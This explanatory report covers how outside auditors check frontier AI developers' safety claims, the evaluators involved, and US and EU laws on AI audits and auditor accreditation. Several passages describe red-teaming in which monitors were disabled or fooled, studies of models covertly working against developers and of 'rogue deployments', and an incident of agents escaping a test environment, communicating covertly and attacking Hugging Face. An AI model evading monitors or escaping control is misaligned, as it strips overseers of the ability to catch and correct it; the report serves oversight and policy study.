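# Independent auditing of frontier AI developers: auditors, their accreditation, and the review of developer evidence

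## What a frontier AI audit is and who carries it out

In a frontier AI audit, an outside body with access to confidential information checks what developers of the most capable AI systems claim about safety and security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines "frontier" as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art, which in practice means the products of a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under this definition, an auditor verifies the developer's claims and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the developer's own policies. The audit covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

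Other industries have long worked this way. Outside accountants examine a company's books before investors rely on them. Independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners to prevent fires, a comparison made by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of the paper above (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). AI developers also hire outside testers, but the developers have mostly chosen whom to hire, what to show them and what to publish.

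### Five terms and one claim

People who write about AI often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Even the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 uses the phrase "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anyone who commissions such work needs to keep the terms apart. Suppose a developer states that "our monitoring covers all internal use of the model". Staff at these companies run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) on the company's own code and machines, and the developer is claiming that a monitoring system covers every one of them.

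An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how researchers usually put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyse its responses. For the example claim, an evaluator might collect records of agents at work, plant misconduct in some of them, run them past the monitor (often itself a model) and count the alarms. A catch rate of 95 cases in 100 would be useful to know, but it wouldn't support the word "all" in the claim, because the test leaves out any agent on a machine where nobody installed the monitor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the settings of the test.

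In **red-teaming**, testers act as adversaries and try to get past a system's defenses. METR, a US non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, did this at Anthropic in early 2026. According to METR's publication list, *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the researcher, acting in place of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, it says the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. Red-teaming can refute a claim about "all internal use" by finding a single unmonitored route, but if it finds none, that shows only that those testers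 found none in the time and the part of the system they had.

An **audit** of the same claim would start by testing the word "all". The auditor would ask the monitoring team to list every route by which people or agents reach the model. It would then build a second list from records that the monitoring team does not control, such as compute allocations and the register of access permissions, and compare the two. It would sample sessions from the second list and look for each one in the monitor's logs. It would also ask engineers about exceptions, such as an experiment run with the monitor off or a tool added last week, and read the policy on who may grant them. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should be able to see compute allocation and governance records and interview staff. The audit may also include evaluation and red-teaming. The auditor then signs a conclusion, for example that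 monitoring between March and June covered all but two of the routes it found, and reports what passed through those two. How far a reader should trust that conclusion depends on how much the auditor saw for itself, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

**Certification** is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A certifier would check each requirement in the standard, for instance that a developer log every internal session and review each alarm within a day. A weak standard limits what the certificate shows. If the standard required monitoring only of "high-risk" use, a developer could be certified even though its claim to monitor all use was false. Much of the detail that a standard for frontier AI would need is still unwritten. The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own industry group, has a standard called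 AEF-1, but it covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators work, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*.

**Accreditation** is an authority's recognition that a body is competent and independent enough to audit. The authority may later withdraw it. The authority does not test the claims being audited, so when an accredited auditor signs the conclusion on monitoring, the accreditation itself is not evidence that the monitor works.

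### Why publication does not settle the claim

A developer could try publishing its evidence instead of using an auditor. For the example claim, it would have to release a map of its internal systems, the rules that trigger the monitor's alarm and the gaps it already knows about, all of which an intruder could use. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than there is now, but they accept that many such details are legitimately confidential.

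Even full disclosure would not help most readers, because the material takes expertise to interpret. The meaning of a 95% catch rate, for example, depends on how the testers built the cases, how closely those cases resemble agents' everyday work, and whether the company ran the test several times and kept the best result. According to the paper, the public can rarely tell from what developers publish today under what precise conditions a test took place, whether its result generalises, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. Uncovering a withheld finding requires someone to look in the developer's files. The "system cards" that developers issue with new models often mention evaluations but give few details of how they reached the results. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the non-profit Transluce, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

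An audit, like a financial audit, only moves the public's trust from the developer to the auditor, who has seen evidence that the public cannot see. The auditor's competence, sources of income and freedom to publish therefore matter as much as its methods. Even so, an auditor with no stake in the result is a more reliable source than a company waiting to release its product.

### The bodies at work

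Hardly anybody yet does the whole job just described. What exists is a collection of bodies that each do parts of it.

The best-known are **non-profit evaluators**. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team and became independent in 2023 under its founder Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It became known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete alone. In 2026 it also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and attacked both companies' monitoring systems. Its Frontier Risk Report probably comes nearest to an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive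 to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR was assessing how much risk the agents posed, not checking each company's claims against a standard, and it relied partly on the companies' own statements, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible.

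Apollo Research concentrates on deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes its current work at OpenAI as examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce builds tools for analysing the behaviour of agents and investigates incidents. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Reviewing a company's evaluations, rather than testing its models directly, is close to what an auditor does with a client's own controls. Smaller non-profits cover single fields, as SecureBio does with biology.

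**Commercial firms** are a more mixed group. Vals AI builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, for professional work. According to *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, by its investor 8VC, developers use the tests to measure how well their models perform, and businesses use them to decide what to buy. Gray Swan, a security company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University, is named as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will analyse OpenAI's models during training. This looks more like consultancy than auditing because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Large consultancies are involved too. Anthropic is taking in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business,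 to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

**Government institutes** test models too. Founders Pledge (2026) notes that the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examine models for dangerous properties before release and that developers take part voluntarily. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator and has had binding powers over frontier AI since August 2026. METR, a private organization, lists the British institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the AI Office.

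AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, belongs to none of these groups. Brundage co-founded it in 2025 and launched it in January 2026 as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It drafts standards (some of its staff helped to write AEF-1), advises on policy and develops tools. One tool, BenchRisk, rates the quality of benchmarks, and an auditor could use it to vouch for a developer's private tests without revealing their contents. "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly," Brundage wrote at the launch, though he did announce pilot projects. One pilot has since taken place with Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains how AVERI tested the Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment, which hid the questions from Google and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained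 model) from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. MINT Research calls this a double-blind audit, but in the terms used above it was an evaluation carried out under unusually good conditions.

### How large the sector is

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes government-licensed verification bodies, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is about five times its total contributions in 2024, which were $13.6 million according to the tax filing cited by CNBC (2026). Donors may pay out a commitment over several years, however, so METR's yearly income has perhaps grown by less. METR had also shared in a large pledge before. In October 2024, The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, committed about $38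 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on evaluations (RAND, 2024).

Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, its chief executive told CNBC. In August it announced a $40 million funding round, at a valuation of $400 million according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Gray Swan also raised $40 million. Much of this commercial funding will presumably go into products for business customers rather than audits. AVERI had $7.5 million at its launch, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff and two years of work.

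Frontier AI developers are much larger than the organizations that evaluate them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai, based on public profiles and websites, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI employ more than 11,000 people, 373 of whom work full-time on safety. The first three companies said the safety figure was too low but declined to provide a better one. METR, the most prominent outside evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Even by the disputed estimate, that is less than a seventh of the combined safety staff whose work it would have to check, and METR cannot assign all its people to one company. Money alone will not close the gap quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports Barnes's complaint that METR has struggled to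 hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, and the developers make lucrative offers to the same few people.

### The summer of 2026

Until that summer, AI auditing was what CNBC describes as a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Then OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and mounted a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the episode. In other cases, agents broke into outside websites and behaved unexpectedly on US government ones. Because these agents were working inside the developers' own operations, tests of released products would not have caught them, and attention turned to the companies' internal practices. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work within the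 company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. The White House accord came later that month. California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors, and by November both companies had begun pilots with embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's terms much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Experts quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) doubt the companies' motives and see them setting the terms of their own oversight shortly before they sell shares to the public. Pressure now also comes from outside the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

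## Which laws and commitments call for an audit

So far, the only US law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor is one that Illinois enacted in July 2026, and the requirement takes effect in January 2028. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The European Union relies on outside tests of models and on its own regulator. The commitments that companies made at the White House are not binding.

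### Does the Illinois Act apply?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, sets two tests, the first of which concerns the model. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), including those used in later training such as fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of that size, so it can have duties before it has a product to sell.

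Under the other test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All of the group's revenue counts, not just revenue from AI, so a laboratory with few customers of its own qualifies if its parent company has enough revenue. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has only $300 million in revenue does not qualify, however dangerous its model is. Only large developers must be audited, but smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

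The Act is less clear about companies that build on someone else's model. The count covers the "original training run" as well as the changes a developer makes afterwards. On one reading, a company that adds a little training to a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer if the original run exceeded the threshold. A large company in that position would be wise to take legal advice well before 2028.

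### What the auditor must check

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. It does not cover the deadlines for reporting incidents, the registration duty or the protection of whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole Act, but the Act's text limits it to "this Section".

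The core of Section 10 is the frontier AI framework, a public document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer would see such a risk, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

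A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework, so the auditor's main job is to compare what the company wrote with what it does. The Act sets no minimum level of safety. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, so the audit is easier to pass for a company that promised less. This may well encourage company lawyers to draft frameworks cautiously.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section therefore has to check the developer's public claims too. For example, if a company claims to monitor all internal use and the auditor finds an unmonitored route for such use, the auditor would have to ask what grounds the company had for its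 claim.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes the audit methods and the kinds of information reviewed.

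Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Since few such standards exist yet for frontier AI, the first auditors will have wide discretion over what counts as substantial compliance.

### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and neither payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

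The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to running systems. An auditor who needs them will have to argue that they fall under "materials" or, more safely, write them into the contract.

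### Who sees the report, and what failure costs

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

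Illinois officials have no right under the Act to the unredacted report. They may ask the developer for access, but only "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, the developer decides what to redact, and the officials who enforce the law cannot see the redacted text. The auditor can see it, but the Act gives the auditor no say over the redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

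Only the Attorney General can sue. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, failing to publish the report, making a forbidden false statement and failing to comply with its own framework. An unfavorable audit report is therefore not itself a violation, but it may describe one. The penalties are small for these companies, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue even at the $500 million threshold. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

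### One developer's calendar

Tarn, an invented company, has revenue of $430 million in 2026 and $620 million in 2027, and it trains its first frontier model in 2027.

| Date | Event | Tarn's duty under SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; respect whistleblower protections |
| October 2027 | Releases the model | Publish a short transparency report on its uses and restrictions |
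| January 1, 2028 | Becomes a large developer, because its 2027 revenue now counts | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; publish a framework and follow it |
| March 31, 2028 | 90 days have passed | Retain an auditor |
| Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule | Assesses risk from its own use of the model | Send the state a summary |
| September 15, 2028 | Receives the audit report | Publish the summary and redacted report, and send the state its copy, by October 15 |
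| Early 2029 | Revenue for 2028 again exceeds $500 million | Retain an auditor for the second annual audit |

The 90-day grace period applies only to the audit. Tarn needs a framework from the first day of 2028, so it has to write one while it is still too small for the duty to apply. A company that already meets both tests gets no grace period. It must file its disclosure statement by January 1, 2027, or pay $1,000 for each day it is late. Its framework and audit duties both begin a year after that date.

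The Act requires Tarn to retain an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Because the 30-day period for publication starts when the auditor delivers the report, a slow audit delays everything after it, and it's hard to tell when a late audit should count as a missing one. If the auditor finds that Tarn's engineers used a new model for six weeks without the risk review Tarn promised in its framework, the redacted report should mention this, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would let a company find such gaps in private.

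### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. With each new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. Illinois copied both requirements and added an audit requirement.

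New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and published accounts of it differ. Levi and colleagues write that it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and that it defines catastrophic risk by harm to 100 people, not 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the amended New York act, S.8828. The higher figures seem to come from the version that the legislature passed in 2025, before the amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither state requires an annual independent audit, so the disagreement does not affect audits.

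California's rules may yet become more like Illinois's. The state's expert group was due to report in November 2026 on embedded evaluators and audit standards. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors themselves.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it may do the evaluation itself.

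Developers may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It may also skip the test if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, developers may use this second exception more often than the drafters hoped.

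Even without the exceptions, this would not be an audit, because the outsiders need not check whether the company follows its own framework. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for checking this, and it receives the signatories' frameworks and their reports on each model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may also evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

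A developer in Europe faces no yearly audit, but the regulator can send in its own experts and impose far larger fines than Illinois can. The weakness of Article 92 is that a review takes place only if the Commission decides to start one.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, the accord calls for internal teams for monitoring capabilities and for oversight, independent external audits, and a board committee that oversees both the internal and the external reports. The committee is a useful addition because SB 315 requires a developer to publish its audit report but doesn't require its directors to read it.

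The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a signatory could argue that a round of outside model tests is enough. The accord's promises are not binding in themselves, but SB 315 in Illinois may give them some legal weight. A signatory that tells the public an outside auditor checks its management of catastrophic risk, when none does, has probably made the kind of false statement that the law prohibits.

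### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It included a subtitle on transparency and independent verification and would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The provisions on frontier AI became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23 and the House referred to committee the same day. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January and will then have to be reintroduced.

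The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that shows what a stronger audit duty might look like. It provides for two kinds of outside review. The first is an annual compliance audit, with much of the wording taken from Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill would cover a start-up with $300 million in revenue, which SB 315 does not, if the start-up spent as heavily as frontier companies usually do. The auditor would have a right of access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials.

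The second review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization, or IVO, a term California also uses for the auditors it designates. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company has followed its own framework, and people will disagree about how to weigh, for example, medical advances against a small chance of mass death. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limit on its access.

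The bill would also let the regulator see more than Illinois does, although its drafting is untidy. One provision gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce access to the redacted compliance report, while another requires the developer to send that official an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $30 million.

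The bill's effect on state laws is disputed. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. OpenAI backed the bill in September. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte and that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

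Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any federal AI law uncertain. An executive order of December 2025 also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Illinois could come under similar pressure before 2028.

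Under SB 315, the state agency can designate a federal law that requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports, and a developer that complies with that law then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the same extent. This possibility is not a good reason for developers to delay their preparations. The FRONTIER Act as introduced allows a year between enactment and the first compliance audit, so even if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, the Illinois duty would begin first.

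## How auditors are accredited and supervised

Illinois's SB 315 requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, but no state official checks this before the audit begins, so in practice the developer decides whether an auditor is competent enough. Two California laws will go somewhat further, starting in 2028 and 2029. Most other proposals for AI copy how governments supervise auditors in medicine, food and finance, where supervision has a mixed record.

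### The accreditation chain

Accreditation usually works as a chain in which each body examines the one below it. In Britain, the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the single national accreditation body. Accreditation bodies from other countries review its work under international agreements. UKAS assesses firms that want to do testing, inspection or certification. Its assessors read a firm's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and watch them work. If the firm passes, UKAS accredits it for a listed set of activities, reassesses it regularly and can suspend its accreditation. The accredited firm then examines the company that makes the product, and UKAS does not judge that company or its product. The United States has several private accreditation bodies instead of a single national one.

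Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish the rules for each link.

| Standard | What it covers | Who might need it in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | UKAS or a similar body |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement | A firm that examines a developer's physical security |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | A firm that issues certificates under 42001 |
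| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An evaluator that runs set tests on models |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify claims | An auditor who checks whether monitoring covers all internal use |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A firm that certifies a model, if a suitable standard existed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | The developer |
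| ISO/IEC 42006 | Extra requirements for those who certify under 42001 | The same firm as under 17021-1 |

Only the last two deal specifically with AI. Of the others, 17029 is probably the closest to what a frontier AI auditor does, since it covers checking whether somebody else's statement is true. Verifiers of companies' greenhouse-gas reports already work under it. The laboratory standard, 17025, would suit evaluators in principle, but it requires a laboratory to show that its methods give valid results and how uncertain those results are. Few evaluators could yet do this for a test of whether a model hides its intentions, and the next model may make the test useless.

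### What a management-system certificate leaves out

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must have a management system for AI, which is the set of policies, roles and routines through which it runs its AI work. It must assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under the standard. UKAS is developing accreditation for the firms that issue these certificates.

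Suppose a developer's procedure says that a biologist must test each new model for help with biological weapons before release. The certifier asks for the record of one release, finds a dated test report with the right signature and marks the requirement as met. The biologist might have found that the model gave useful help, and a manager might have released it anyway after filling in the form for accepting a risk. The management system could still conform, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The certifier has checked that the company has a procedure and uses it. This is useful to know, because a company with no record of such tests probably doesn't do them reliably, but the certificate is not evidence that the model is safe.

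For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, a broad term for checking AI systems and telling others how far to trust them. Many made a similar complaint about ISO/IEC 42001, that it often requires only that a process exist, not that the company carry it out well. One auditor said that a company could comply with some criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount.

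### The PIP breast implants

This kind of certification failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under European law and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV did not examine the company's business records or order tests on the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

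Invoices would have shown that PIP, a French breast implant maker, was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, and had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French appeal courts later found PIP's certifier, TÜV, negligent. The EU now requires certifiers of higher-risk devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years, and joint teams of national and Commission assessors check the certifiers.

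For an AI auditor, the closest equivalent to the gel invoices is a record that the monitoring team does not control, such as the developer's compute allocations.

### California's SB 813

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, on September 9, 2026. The law creates the status of independent verification organization (IVO). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

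The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules. An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, information that addresses the designation criteria, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check all this. The agency writes the criteria, but it must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment;
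- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including those that its fees create;
- is independent of the company it assesses and free from its control in reaching conclusions.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. Misrepresentations in audit reports are included, but the law doesn't require an IVO to send its reports to the agency and has no provision for inspecting an IVO's files. The agency may therefore depend on complaints to learn of such misrepresentations, unless it makes access to files a condition of designation.

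Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods, and describe any changes to the details in its application and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It need not report how many audits it did or what it found.

The law explicitly makes hiring an IVO optional, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The framework may at first be used mainly outside California. A developer that must hire an auditor under Illinois law could cite the auditor's IVO status as a sign of competence.

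SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but another clause says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. It is therefore unclear whether a body such as METR, which mostly tests models and reviews risk reports, would qualify. The agency will probably have to settle this in its rules.

### How the bill changed

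Many descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy, for example, prints the final text below a summary that still says the bill creates a commission. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill went through at least four quite different forms.

In 2025 the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

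By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption, and a new state commission would designate the bodies, now called IVOs. They could still certify models and withdraw the certificates, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that IVOs, unlike static regulation, could adapt their oversight as the technology changed, and compared them to the private board that writes American accounting standards. TechNet, an industry association, objected that the scheme lacked clear incentives and sufficient guardrails.

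The June version dropped certification. Instead, a seven-member commission would have published two kinds of standard, one for minimum compliance with the law and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) calls "super-auditors", would have specialised in the advanced kind. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

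The final version omits the commission and the two standards. The agency must consider standards published by others and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, accepted this one 37 to 0. The changes left opponents little to object to, but they also removed most of what would have made an IVO's opinion matter to a developer.

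### The auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is less ambitious than SB 813 but has more legal force. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

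If a frontier developer voluntarily had someone check whether it follows the framework it published under SB 53, that would appear to be a covered audit, but a plain test of a model's abilities probably would not be. It's less clear whether "state law" includes Illinois law. Registrants have to list the California laws under which they audit, which suggests that it does not.

To register, an auditor must provide its name and contact details, that list of laws, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though it may black out trade secrets. Nobody examines whether the methods work, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. In that sense, the registry is closer to a business licence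 than to accreditation.

Auditors face stricter duties once registered. An auditor may not audit its own work, such as a monitoring system it helped design. It may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The team as a whole must have the necessary skills. The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years, and it may not stop its employees from reporting misconduct or punish them for doing so.

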